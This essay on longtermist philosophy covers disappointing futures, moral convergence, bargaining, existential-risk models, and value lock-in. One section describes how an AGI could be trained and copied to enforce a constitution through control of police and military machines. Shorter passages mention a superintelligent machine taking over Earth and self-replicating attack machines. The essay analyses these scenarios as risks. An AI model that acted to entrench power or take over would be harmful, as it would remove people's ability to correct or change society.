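Michael Dickens raised a similar worry with a less technical argument in *“Disappointing Futures” Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* (2020). By a disappointing future, he means one in which humanity avoids extinction and dystopia but never comes close to what it could have achieved. In his simplest example, the present continues. The population settles at around 10 billion, everyone becomes rich by today's standards and somewhat happier, nobody settles other planets, and wild animals go on suffering in such numbers that their suffering far outweighs human happiness. Dickens doesn't think this is the most likely future, but he suspects that most people would describe something like it if asked about life in a thousand years.

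How disappointing such a future would be depends on moral assumptions. Staying on Earth is a huge loss on the total view and may be no loss to someone who sees no value in creating extra people. But the animal suffering is bad on almost any view that gives animals moral weight, whether or not creating happy lives has value on that view.

Dickens's best argument is that human life has improved largely because people gain by helping each other, as when someone invents a useful product and sells it. Animals and people who don't yet exist have nothing to sell, so improving their prospects would require selfless effort on a scale that has rarely, if ever, changed a whole civilisation. People also tend not to act on their values when doing so is inconvenient. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 32 per cent of respondents said that animals should have the same rights as people, but only about 5 per cent of people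 are vegetarian.

Dickens also argues, less convincingly, that interstellar travel may be too difficult and unrewarding for anyone to bother with, that competition may weed out altruists, and that people generally underestimate how often things stay the same. The last argument works well for forecasts about next year but poorly over thousands of years, as he partly concedes. He presents only the arguments for expecting disappointment, and says he could list many on the other side.

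He also asked members of a Facebook group for people interested in effective altruism, and got 12 replies.

| Question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity achieves its long-term potential | 19 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Chance that it lasts and avoids dystopia but never achieves its potential | 39 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Chance that the long-term future is better than today, but less than 1,000 times better | 41 per cent | 40 per cent |

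Going by the mean answers, humanity would achieve its potential in about a third of the futures that avoid catastrophe and dystopia. Dickens was more pessimistic, giving even odds of a fairly sudden existential catastrophe and a one in 50 chance of achieving humanity's potential. These figures are evidence of little more than what a few interested people thought. Answers to each question ranged from 0.1 per cent or less to 90 per cent or more. MacAskill's own view is close to an expected value of less than 0.1 if humanity survives, which is also a judgement rather than a model's output.

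### Is the best future the right comparison?

A future can score low without being bleak, as the example of common-sense utopia showed. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says that the present world, even without its suffering, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

Moorhouse also allows that the argument doesn't refute some easygoing views. Someone might care mainly that their own part of the universe goes well and that nothing morally repugnant happens elsewhere. They could be satisfied with a future that used almost none of its potential, because they don't count unused potential as a loss. Moorhouse thinks such views are harder to defend than they first appear, though not hopeless.

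Another reader of the thread accepts that the island is tiny but objects to sailing for it. This reader compares society to a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, and thinks we should improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better ones. The ship might then settle somewhere very good without ever coming near the best. The reader adds that Moorhouse and MacAskill seem to expect to miss the island anyway, and that people who aim for a distant target and miss may end up nowhere good.

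The value scale gives no reason to prefer either approach. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the mostly-great threshold has no special significance, and that moving from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as moving from 0.45 to 0.55. MacAskill also warns against committing to any particular vision of the best future, and would rather help society reach a position from which it can steer well. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether future people would steer towards the best if they had the chance.

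## Would a civilisation with some good values go on to reach most of what is possible?

If future people have trillions of years to improve, a poor start may not matter much. Nick Bostrom raised this possibility in an email that Beckstead (2013) published in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. Bostrom wrote that many civilisations, if good enough to begin with, might "over time asymptote to the optimal track", meaning they would get closer and closer to the best course available.

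Forethought takes him to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value is good enough to achieve 90 per cent. The same future can't achieve both, so the 1 per cent must be what the civilisation would achieve if its values and institutions never improved. It would have plenty of time to improve them. By Ord's figures, a civilisation that spent a million years thinking before it set out would lose only 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies.

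If Bostrom's suggestion is right, nearly all futures are worth either almost nothing or almost everything. Raising a civilisation's starting level from 0.01 to 0.02 would then change very little, because the civilisation would end up at about 0.9 either way. If civilisations instead stay roughly where they start, the same change would double the value of the future. Bostrom was cautious about the idea, and added that global values and coordination might vary by degrees and affect the long-term outcome by degrees. Beckstead agreed that a great deal depends on whether lasting civilisations converge, and thought nobody should take convergence for granted.

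### Three conditions

The fullest examination of the idea is Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). It accepts that the target is narrow, as the previous section described, but points out that people can hit narrow targets by aiming at them, as engineers do when they build aircraft. For people to reach a mostly-great future in the same deliberate way, their moral views would need to converge, and the convergence would have to be:

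- widespread, so that most people with power share it;
- accurate, so that they are right about what makes the future good;
- motivational, so that they care enough to act on it.

The last condition requires people to want to do whatever is best, which philosophers call wanting the good *de dicto*. This motive is unusual. Someone who helps the poor because she has it would switch if she learned that something else did more good, while someone who simply cares about the poor would carry on. Only the *de dicto* motive reliably leads people to look for their own mistakes.

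Forethought thinks this kind of convergence is unlikely, even under good conditions, but doesn't estimate how unlikely. MacAskill has estimated how valuable the future will be if humanity survives, as a share of how valuable it could be. In *What We Owe the Future* he put it at less than 1 per cent. He moved closer to 10 per cent after encountering some of the arguments below, and settled on 5 to 10 per cent after studying them further.

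### Would reflection bring people together?

People widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but mostly because these are useful for very different goals. People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, defended polygamy for decades before its president announced a revelation against it in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government. And hardly anyone has reflected on their values for long. Forethought compares this to two people who start from the same spot and each walk 10 metres. They will still be close together, but they may not be after 100 miles.

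In a simple model, each stage of reflection moves a person's values one step in a random direction. After 10,000 stages, two people who began with identical values will typically be about 140 steps apart. If each stage also moves them 1 per cent closer to a common point, they will typically be only about 10 steps apart, however long they reflect. More reflection therefore brings agreement only if something pulls people towards the same values, such as arguments that any careful mind would find convincing.

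Past moral progress might be evidence of such a pull. Most societies have turned against slavery, and even dictatorships now pretend to be democratic. But we judge the past by values that the same history gave us, so it might have looked like progress wherever it had led. Many reforms also happened because the victims protested, organised and went on strike. Chickens and people who will never exist can't do that, and future engineers could design digital servants that never complain.

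Superintelligent advisers would help by correcting factual mistakes and bad logic, which cause a good deal of moral disagreement. They could also simulate how each person's views would develop over millions of years, but the person might not want to follow the results. Forethought gives the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You may suspect that after countless years of reflection you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger, but you would probably still buy it. People might also choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians usually do.

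In his 2004 paper "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Yudkowsky proposed building reflection into the system that shapes the future. A very capable AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. People would not have to write out a complete list of human values, which would avoid the risk of ruining the future by leaving one off.

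The result would depend on how the AI extrapolated. It would have to decide how much weight to give first intuitions relative to simple general theories, how to resolve contradictions, and how far people could move from where they began. If people wanted different answers to these questions, the AI would need a reason to prefer one set. It would also have little to act on if people's improved wishes mostly conflicted.

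A person might reject even the world that an enhanced version of themselves considers ideal. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on dividing the future among different values, quotes a thought experiment in which Carlsmith meets a vastly enhanced version of himself. The enhanced Carlsmith shows him an ideal world of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. This world probably isn't conscious, and the best explanation he can give of its appeal is that it is a bit like happiness. The ordinary Carlsmith is tempted to create a field of happy puppies instead, but his enhanced self warns him that this would be a ridiculously severe mistake. It isn't obvious which of them should decide.

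### With and without moral facts

Forethought's main argument against convergence is that people may not act on the moral truth even if there is one. If moral realism is correct, some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them, so people have a common truth to discover. But that truth might be very strange and far from anything they want. If moral beliefs automatically motivate people, they may avoid learning the truth, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If moral beliefs don't automatically motivate them, they may accept the truth and ignore it, like people who believe they should give more to charity and don't.

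If moral realism is false, what is good might depend on what each person would want after ideal reflection. People would find it easier to care about the good, but they would have no reason to arrive at the same idea of it. To agree on a near-best future, they would need to agree on what wellbeing is, which experiences are best, what sort of brain or computer produces those experiences most efficiently, and how to weigh them against everything else. Some readers answered that on reflection they would want other people to get what they want too. MacAskill doubts it, because after so much change both they and the other people might be unrecognisable. He compares these readers to a six-year-old who is sure a classmate will be their best friend for ever.

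Forethought concludes that humans are unlikely to converge on the same moral view unless aliens and AIs would too. If something about the world leads minds to the right view, it should lead many kinds of mind there. Otherwise, shared human nature is too weak an influence to bring everyone to the same very specific view. That last step supports the conclusion only if acting on a slightly different view would lose most of the value. Two people with different ideas of perfect happiness might both fill the stars with happy minds, and each might think the other's future worth a good deal.

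### When the rich run out of things to buy

Another argument assumes only that people have a weak wish to do good. Selfish spending brings less and less satisfaction as people get richer, while doing twice as much good may seem twice as valuable to them. So we should expect very rich people to eventually spend nearly everything on doing good.

Suppose a person divides a yearly budget between x dollars for themselves and y dollars for moral goods, and that their satisfaction is

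U(x, y) = ln x + y / 1,000,000

Each extra dollar of selfish spending adds 1/x, which shrinks as x grows, while each extra dollar of moral spending always adds a millionth. The person therefore spends on themselves until x reaches 1 million, where an extra dollar adds the same amount either way, and spends the rest on moral goods. If they cared a tenth as much about moral goods, the moral term would be y / 10,000,000 and they would switch at 10 million.

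| Yearly budget | Moral share | Moral share with a tenth of the concern |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $10 million | 90 per cent | 0 |
| $1 billion | 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent |
| $1 trillion | 99.9999 per cent | 99.999 per cent |

If people are rich enough, it hardly matters how strongly they care about doing good, as long as they care somewhat. Forethought expects that the people who decide how society goes after advanced AI arrives will be millions or even billions of times richer than we are.

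Today's billionaires don't behave much like the model. They own about 16 trillion dollars, which would earn 800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about 50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. But this is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because they reinvest most of what they earn and could still give those savings away later. MacAskill notes that giving may be 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend.

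A more serious problem is that moral desires aren't the only ones that keep growing with wealth. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies as other people collect stamps. Let z be the money spent on collecting galaxies:

U(x, y, z) = ln x + y / 1,000,000 + z / 900,000

Each dollar spent on galaxies is now worth slightly more to the person than a dollar spent on moral goods, no matter how many galaxies they already have. So they spend $900,000 on themselves, everything else on galaxies, and nothing on moral goods. If neither of two desires has diminishing returns, all the remaining money goes to the stronger one, even if it is only slightly stronger.

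Rivalry can have a similar effect. Someone who wants to be the richest person in the world stops caring about more money once they are, but if many people want this, no amount of money can satisfy them all. Moral desires can also be mistaken, as in Forethought's example of someone who builds endless temples to a favourite god. The argument from wealth is therefore a good reason to expect vast projects, but gives little reason to think they will be worthwhile.

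Patience might also favour altruists. If a group begins with 1 per cent of the world's wealth and its savings grow by 5 per cent a year while everyone else's grow by 4, it will own over 99 per cent after a thousand years. People who care about future generations have a reason to save like that. But so do patient egoists and patient fanatics, and others may make the most important decisions long before then.

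### The immortal dictator

Forethought tests the idea of convergence by imagining an immortal dictator with all the power in the world and unlimited wealth and advice. A surprising number of people who read drafts of its work thought that even this dictator would probably discover what is good and do it.

The dictator might do so, but could also learn what is good and not care. Even if moral knowledge were sure to change the dictator's mind, a dictator who liked things as they were could forbid advisers to discuss it, or irreversibly commit every galaxy to some present purpose. The future could be anywhere from close to the best possible to close to the worst, depending on what the dictator wanted.

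Bostrom could answer that he meant only civilisations that are good enough to begin with, and that a dictatorship isn't one. That is fair, but he would need to say which civilisations qualify. If a civilisation is good enough only when its most powerful members already want to find out what is best and do it, he is assuming the motive that is hardest to explain.

### Trade between people who disagree

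Forethought is more hopeful about futures in which only some people (at least one in a million, or about 8,000 today) aim at what is best and the rest trade with them. For example, a collector who badly wants Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait can acquire most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's money, because the owners would rather have the cash. People can also trade for moral reasons. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter, and both will think the world is better for it.

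*Stratified Utopia* has a worked example. One group mostly wants resources near the Earth, and another mostly wants distant galaxies. Let x be the share of nearby resources that goes to the far-minded group, and y its share of distant ones. Then:

value to the near-minded group = 100 × (1 − x) + (1 − y)

value to the far-minded group = x + 100 × y

Either group would get 101 if it had everything. The first two rows of the table follow the essay, and the last two extend the example to a far-minded group that starts with 1 per cent of each kind of resource.

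| Arrangement | Near-minded group gets | Far-minded group gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no trade | 50% of its maximum | 50% of its maximum |
| Equal shares, then a bargain | 99% | 99% |
| Far-minded group has 1%, no trade | 99% | 1% |
| Far-minded group has 1%, then a bargain | 99.5% | 50.5% |

The bargains here maximise the product of the two groups' gains, a standard rule known as Nash bargaining. In the last row, the small group gives up its 1 per cent of nearby resources and receives about half of the distant ones. The large group also gains, because it hardly wanted the distant galaxies.

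Groups with different values can also gain by sharing resources. If hedonists want bliss and others want wisdom, they might create beings that are both blissful and wise, and each side could get nearly everything it wanted from the same resources. Advanced AI might make such deals easier by finding them and enforcing contracts that neither side could break.

Trade helps much less when groups want the same galaxies for different things. Forethought gives the example of two people who both value worship but serve different gods, and who have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. On linear views the best use of resources is likely to be very specific, so a compromise between two such views may be worth little to either. Each side might do about as well by keeping its own share.

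The result then depends on how large a share the right view has at the start. Forethought's rough guess is that, when the bargaining takes place, altruists will be about ten times as common among people whose desires keep growing with resources as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists will make up about 1 per cent of that group. Even if they all agreed about what was best, without useful trades they would use only about 1 per cent of the contested resources well.

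This is in tension with the argument from wealth. Trade is easiest while most people want things they can have enough of, but great wealth satisfies those desires and leaves only the ones that can't be satisfied. Forethought observes that the same bargaining procedure could therefore give very different results depending on when people used it. Trade also fails if a few people hold all the power and none of them has the right values, or if a majority bans something that a minority values highly.

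### What threats could do

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats, such as the earlier example of threatening to torture simulated people. Whether or not the victim gives in, they will probably think the world is worse than if the person threatening them had never existed.

MacAskill illustrates the danger with a future in which people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats. If they use everything else as well as possible, and the worst use of resources counts w times as much as the best, the future is worth

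0.99 − 0.01 × w

With equal weights this is 0.98, so the threats remove only 2 per cent of the value. At a weight of 10, the top of MacAskill's range for suffering, the future is still worth 0.89. At 100 it is worth −0.01, and extinction would be slightly better.

Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make them, so they could lose most of their resources to people who threaten more readily. Laws against extortion would help, but it is hard to define what counts as extortion. For example, a man can lawfully tell a friend that he will be miserable unless she gives him money, even if the thought of his misery upsets her. Little public research exists on the problem, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

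Forethought judges when a mostly-great future is likely, taking both trade and threats into account. Joint counting subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the ceiling, while separate counting applies a ceiling to each before subtracting.

| The correct moral view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, joint counting, bad things don't weigh heavily | Likely | Likely |
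| Ceiling, joint counting, bad things weigh heavily | Unlikely | Plausible |
| Ceiling, separate counting | Unlikely | Plausible |
| No ceiling | Uncertain, or unlikely if bad things weigh heavily | Unlikely unless views can share resources |

The third row looks too optimistic about a world without threats. As the previous section showed, on separate counting a tiny amount of bad use could halve a vast civilisation's value. Carelessness alone could easily do that much harm.

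### Dividing the stars

If groups with different values each take part of space and use it as they please, the future's value need not be close to zero or one. In the earlier example, a hundred equal groups each had an independent 5 per cent chance of using their share well, so the future would be worth between 0.01 and 0.1 about 98 per cent of the time. If each group's chance were 50 per cent, the future would nearly always be worth between 0.35 and 0.65. Individuals can also divide their own resources between good and selfish uses. So even if some groups converged on the best use of resources, the future could still have an intermediate value, and giving those groups a slightly larger share would make it slightly better.

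*Stratified Utopia* proposes devoting the Earth and its surroundings to values that people can satisfy on a human scale, such as raising children or going to parties, and the distant galaxies to values that can always be satisfied further with more resources. Near Earth, people would live much as they do now, but without extreme poverty or factory farms. Further out there would be people with redesigned bodies, then simulated worlds and minds unlike ours, and finally matter arranged to satisfy the most demanding values as fully as possible.

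Dividing space between different values is attractive because nobody has to give up much. If value is linear in resources, leaving the whole Milky Way to everyone else would reduce the value that was possible by one twenty-billionth. People who want ordinary human life to continue would lose almost nothing. The essay argues for dividing space rather than time, because if human life had the first million years and other values had everything afterwards, someone would eventually come to convert our descendants into something else.

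It puts the chance of such a future at about 5 per cent, from four rough estimates.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that care most about them | 75 per cent |
| Both kinds of value have comparable influence when the division happens | 50 per cent |
| They still want different resources at that point | 45 per cent |
| The division lasts | 30 per cent |

The third premise could fail in several ways. Someone with ordinary tastes might tell an AI to make as much money as possible, and the AI would then try to claim the galaxies. People who compete for status might want them too. Long reflection could also persuade people that location doesn't matter, in which case those who had settled for the Earth would have accepted too little.

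A reader objected that some people's ideal worlds are terrible to others. One person may see wild nature as full of suffering, while another may see life under constant AI management as torture. The essay's author replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about the whole universe, so they would mind more about distant galaxies than about Earth. The author conceded that sacred sites are a harder case, because some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish temple in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if someone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it.

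The same reader thought the plan would lose more than 90 per cent of the universe's value, and possibly more, depending on how much of the universe became matter optimised for a single value. The essay allows that the outermost regions might contain nobody whose welfare matters. A hedonist would see such regions as empty of value, while someone with the enhanced Carlsmith's tastes might think them the best part. Giving the Earth to one side and the galaxies to the other doesn't settle that dispute, because on a linear view nearly all the value is in the distant galaxies, and the people who want them would still have to divide them among themselves.

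## Could a good outcome last for trillions of years?

A fair division of the stars would achieve little if the civilisation that agreed to it collapsed a few thousand years later. Even small risks add up over long periods. Thorstad (2022) uses a simple model to work out the consequences in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, and develops the model further in a later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*.

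The model assumes that every century of civilisation has the same value, v, and the same risk, r, of an existential catastrophe. It also assumes that every catastrophe means extinction, with nothing of value afterwards. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is then (1 − r)^i, and the expected value of the future is

V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …]

Call the sum in brackets S. Multiplying S by (1 − r) removes its first term and changes nothing else, so S − (1 − r)S = 1 − r. That gives S = (1 − r)/r, and

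V = v(1 − r)/r

| Risk per century | Expected value of the future | Period with an even chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 4v | 310 years |
| 1 per cent | 99v | 6,900 years |
| 0.01 per cent | about 10,000v | 690,000 years |
| One in a million | about 1 million v | 69 million years |
| 7 in 10 trillion | about 1.4 trillion v | 100 trillion years |

The last row covers the whole stelliferous era, if it lasts for 10^12 centuries. An even chance of surviving that long requires (1 − r)^(10^12) = 1/2, so r, the risk per century, must be about ln 2 / 10^12, or 7 × 10^−13. Ord puts the risk from natural disasters alone at about one in 10,000 per century, which is more than 100 million times too high.

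A civilisation in danger could burn its fuel early so that it would lose less if it were destroyed, but it would still have to collect the fuel. Reaching half of the accessible galaxies would take almost 30 billion years even at light speed. To have a 50% chance of surviving that long, the civilisation would need to keep its risk of destruction to about 2 in a billion per century.

### Why the risk has to fall

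Suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, and surviving it is worth v + v(1 − r)/r, which equals v/r. The benefit is therefore

f × r × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of civilisation, whether the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1. Thorstad concludes that people who think the world is very dangerous can't also assume that saving it would secure a vast future. Even cutting a 20 per cent risk by nine-tenths in this and every future century would add only 45 centuries' worth of value. Growth makes reducing risk somewhat more valuable. If settlers spread in all directions and value grows with the cube of time, cutting this century's risk from 20 per cent to 18 is worth about 60 times the value of the present century.

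To believe in both a high present risk and a vast future, someone has to accept what Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls the time of perils hypothesis. On this hypothesis, the risk stays high for N centuries and then drops steeply. If V_safe is the value of the future once it has dropped, cutting this century's risk by f is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

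The first term is always less than the value of one century. The second is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of safety. The table shows the value of a 10 per cent cut when the present risk is 20 per cent. The first two rows are Thorstad's, and the third applies his formula to the level of risk required to last through the era.

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
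|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01 per cent | 160v | 27v | 0.1v |
| 7 in 10 trillion | 23 billion v | about 4 billion v | 500,000v |

Thorstad thinks that a dangerous period of 50 centuries would make it very hard for this work to have enormous value. That is true for the levels of later risk he considers, but not if the risk eventually falls low enough for a good outcome to last through the stelliferous era.

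The expected value of the future may be enormous even if the risk is unlikely to fall that far. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the risk stays at 20 per cent per century for ever, and a 1 per cent chance that it drops to 7 in 10 trillion per century after this one. Civilisation will then probably last only a few centuries, but the expected value of the future is about 11 billion centuries' worth. The longer a civilisation survives, the more likely it is that its risk has dropped. Thorstad's argument is therefore a good objection to simply assuming that the future will be long, but it makes the expected value small only if lasting safety is extremely improbable.

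### Reasons to expect safety

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its own power. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a drop in risk of many orders of magnitude. For example, he argues that if unity led a country with 5 per cent of the world's population to act on behalf of all humanity, its stake in preventing a global disaster would rise at most twentyfold, because it already bears 5 per cent of the harm.

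Leopold Aschenbrenner argues from economics that people should spend a growing share of their income on safety as they get richer, because further consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In his model, consumption raises the risk to humanity's survival and safety spending lowers it. Under some conditions, the best policy reduces the risk fast enough to leave a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

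Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that it describes the dangers people fear most, because engineered diseases and hostile AI come more from new technology than from consumption. Safety research can also create dangers. For example, a machine built to deflect asteroids away from the Earth could be used to send one towards it. Countries may also not follow the best policy, because each would rather leave the expense to others.

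Settling other worlds could reduce the risk much faster. If each world has an independent 10 per cent chance of dying out in a century, and survivors always resettle the dead worlds, then the chance that all n worlds die out in the same century is 10^−n. Thirteen worlds would be enough to bring the risk down to the level needed to last the era.

But many of the worst dangers wouldn't be independent. Ord estimates the total existential risk this century at one in six, and attributes almost none of it to natural disasters. A colony on Mars would be very unlikely to stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth. Thorstad accepts that distances of many light years might give people time to prepare, but expects settlement on that scale to take millennia, which would make the dangerous period long.

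### Disasters that spread between stars

Settling more worlds can also add to the danger. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) lists disasters that could start in one star system and destroy all the others. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which space drops into a more stable state and a bubble of destruction spreads at the speed of light. Nobody could see it coming or defend against it. A single group among billions could also cause such a disaster by building a self-copying machine that travels from star to star and attacks every civilisation it finds.

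In a reply to the essay, Ord illustrates the problem with a simple model in which each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying everyone.

| Settled planets | All die out separately | One destroys everyone | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent | 1 in a million | 10 per cent |
| 2 | 1 per cent | 2 in a million | 1 per cent |
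| 6 | 1 in a million | 6 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 1 million | practically zero | 63 per cent | 63 per cent |

On these invented figures, six planets is the safest number. If people settled all 10^11 stars of the Milky Way, each system's risk of starting a galaxy-wide disaster would have to be below 7 × 10^−24 per century for them to have an even chance of lasting through the era.

Ord suggests making most settlements incapable of starting one. These settlements could house people who live well with simple technology, or people in virtual worlds who can't affect anything outside. JordanStone would go further and ban interstellar travel until a system of government can observe and stop every dangerous activity, but concedes that this sounds authoritarian.

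Lukas Finnveden is less worried. He argues that an advanced civilisation could watch for hostile machines and destroy them before they became strong enough to threaten it. A distant attacker would also have to concentrate its energy on a small target, which could dodge unpredictably. He puts the chance that attackers have the advantage in space below 50 per cent. He is more concerned about vacuum decay, but notes that experts gave a much lower probability that technology could trigger it than that it was possible in principle.

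JordanStone argues that anything with a chance above zero will almost certainly happen given enough time. That is true if the chance stays constant, but it may not hold if the chance keeps falling. If the risk starts at 10 per cent per century and halves every century, the total risk over all time is less than 20 per cent. If triggering vacuum decay is physically impossible, it adds no risk, however many worlds people settle.

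If dark energy is constant, the expansion of space will eventually carry groups of galaxies out of one another's reach. A disaster in one group could then no longer spread to the others, but nobody from outside could resettle the group it destroyed.

### How the effects of present acts fade

Even if something done today saves civilisation, it may later stop making a difference. A later catastrophe could destroy that civilisation. Or, if humanity had died out, another species might have built a civilisation in its place. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models both kinds of event with a constant combined annual rate, λ. The chance that neither has happened after t years is e^(−λt).

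He compares two ways to spend a million dollars. Health programmes in poor countries would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would raise the chance of civilisation surviving the next thousand years by p, and its later benefits would have an expected value of

p × ∫ (value on Earth + value per star × number of settled stars) × e^(−λt) dt

| Input | Tarsney's cautious value |
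|---|---|
| Gain in the chance of survival, p | 2 × 10^−14 |
| Start of interstellar settlement | a thousand years from now |
| Speed of settlement | a tenth of light speed |
| People on Earth | 6 billion |
| People per settled star | 300 million |

The figure for p is based on the assumption that all of humanity's work for a thousand years would raise the chance of survival by only one percentage point. With these inputs, the work on existential risk does more good if λ is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3 per cent per century. If nobody ever settles other stars, the threshold falls to about one in 80 million a year.

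The result is so sensitive to λ because the number of settled stars grows roughly with t³ while settlement spreads within the galaxy, and

∫ t³ × e^(−λt) dt = 6/λ⁴

If λ is ten times lower, the work is about 10,000 times more valuable. When λ is one event per 100,000 years, the work is 33,000 times as good as the health programmes, and 99 per cent of the benefit comes within about a million years.

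Very low values of λ can dominate the result even if they are unlikely. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance of interstellar settlement and, given settlement, a one in a thousand chance that λ is at most a millionth. The work on existential risk is then at least 47 times as good as the health programmes. Tarsney is uneasy about relying on such small probabilities. He suggests that people who care about the long-term future should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years instead of trillions. He also expects changes to values and institutions to fade faster than the effects of preventing extinction, because later generations can reverse such changes or would have made them anyway.

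### How values could become permanent

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that changes to values could last as long as the effects of extinction. Human societies have changed constantly so far, but they could eventually settle into a lasting state, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before coming to rest in one slot. Past rulers died, couldn't choose their successors' values, and couldn't make institutions follow their wishes after death, but new technology could remove all three limits.

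The paper takes its definition of lock-in from Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society is locked in once the range of ways it could turn out in the long run has narrowed sharply. Society can still change after that, but only within the narrower range.

The most detailed mechanism uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. A dominant power could lock in a constitution in four steps:

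1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it;
2. give it control of the machines that serve as police and soldiers;
3. store copies of it in many places;
4. regularly restart an original copy to check that the working versions still have the same goals.

Forethought compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means. Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could inspect the other's machines.

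Rulers could also live for ever. Forethought imagines Stalin copying his mind and giving every post in the government, police and army to a copy. A dictator who could design the next generation to approve of the regime wouldn't need to spy on them. People might also redesign themselves. A religious zealot could make himself incapable of doubt, and social pressure could lead many others to make their opinions permanent in the same way.

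Further developments would leave fewer events that could upset such plans. A global government would have no foreign enemies, strong defences could preserve a balance of power, and a society that had discovered everything would face no surprises from new technology. The process could be gradual. *bootstrapping to viatopia* points out that a group might first keep itself in power and fix particular laws or values only later. The point of no return could therefore come before anyone had the means to make a regime permanent.

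Forethought expects the variance in the future's possible value (how widely the possibilities are spread) to shrink by about a third this century. It attributes most of that to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is a subjective judgement, and it depends on AGI arriving soon and speeding up other technology.

These mechanisms could plausibly preserve a regime for a very long time, but preserving one for a trillion years is much harder. An exact copy of an AGI can keep its original goals and still apply them in unexpected ways to a question its makers never considered. A regime with a one in a million chance of breaking down each century would have even odds of lasting 69 million years, which is less than a millionth of the stelliferous era.

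### What permanence preserves

Permanence is valuable only if the outcome that lasts is good. Suppose society is always in either a good state or a bad one. Let a be the chance per century that a good society turns bad, and b the chance that a bad one turns good. If both can happen, the share of time spent in the good state approaches b/(a + b) over time, whichever state came first.

| Good turns bad, per century | Bad turns good, per century | Long-run share of good centuries |
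|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent | 91 per cent |
| Never | 1 per cent | nearly 100 per cent |
| 1 per cent | Never | nearly zero |
| Never | Never | 100 per cent or zero, depending on the start |

The best arrangement makes good states hard to leave and bad ones easy to leave. A technology that makes every regime permanent preserves whatever exists when someone first uses it, good or bad, and so removes the chance that a bad society will improve through reflection.

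*what is lock in* describes Ord's three kinds of permanent dystopia. In an undesired dystopia, people want to change society but can't coordinate. In an enforced one, a small group imposes its wishes on everyone else. In a desired one, people want the world they have and don't realise how much better it could be. The third kind might be the hardest to escape, because nobody would be trying to. Designing the next generation would also make this kind easy to create.

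### Competition between settlers

If nobody locks anything in, competition may change what survives. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom imagines minds that can copy and redesign themselves. Minds that spent time on art, play or friendship would leave fewer copies than minds that only worked, unless those activities were useful. Minds might also hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until nobody conscious was left.

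Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998) applies the same idea to space. Settlers at the frontier descend from those who travelled fastest and launched the most ships, so selection could eventually fill the frontier with settlers who turn whatever they find into more ships and leave exhausted star systems behind.

In "Can Goodness Compete?" (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes two problems. In the first, everyone would prefer a slower race, so a binding agreement to slow down would benefit them all. In the second, some competitors like the race itself, such as "locusts" who want only to spread and consume. They would burn a galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster, so no agreement to slow down could attract them. People with good values might also lose because they refused to lie or exploit others, protected vulnerable humans, or took time to reflect.

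One answer is that spreading may require very little sacrifice. If a few hours of the Sun's output could launch ships towards every reachable galaxy, as Armstrong and Sandberg claimed, settlers could launch as many ships as the locusts and still keep almost all of their fuel for good lives. Burning the rest might add little speed, because no ship can travel faster than light. But even a small difference in speed could matter. Over a billion light years, a ship at 99.9 per cent of light speed arrives about 9 million years before one at 99 per cent, which is enough time to claim a galaxy.

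The race would also end, because settlers travelling at close to light speed would claim nearly all the reachable galaxies within about 100 billion years, the first thousandth of a hundred-trillion-year era. If owners could then defend what they held, they could spend the rest of the era as they liked, and altruists would have lost nothing by waiting. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that defence would win in space, and their confidence surprises him.

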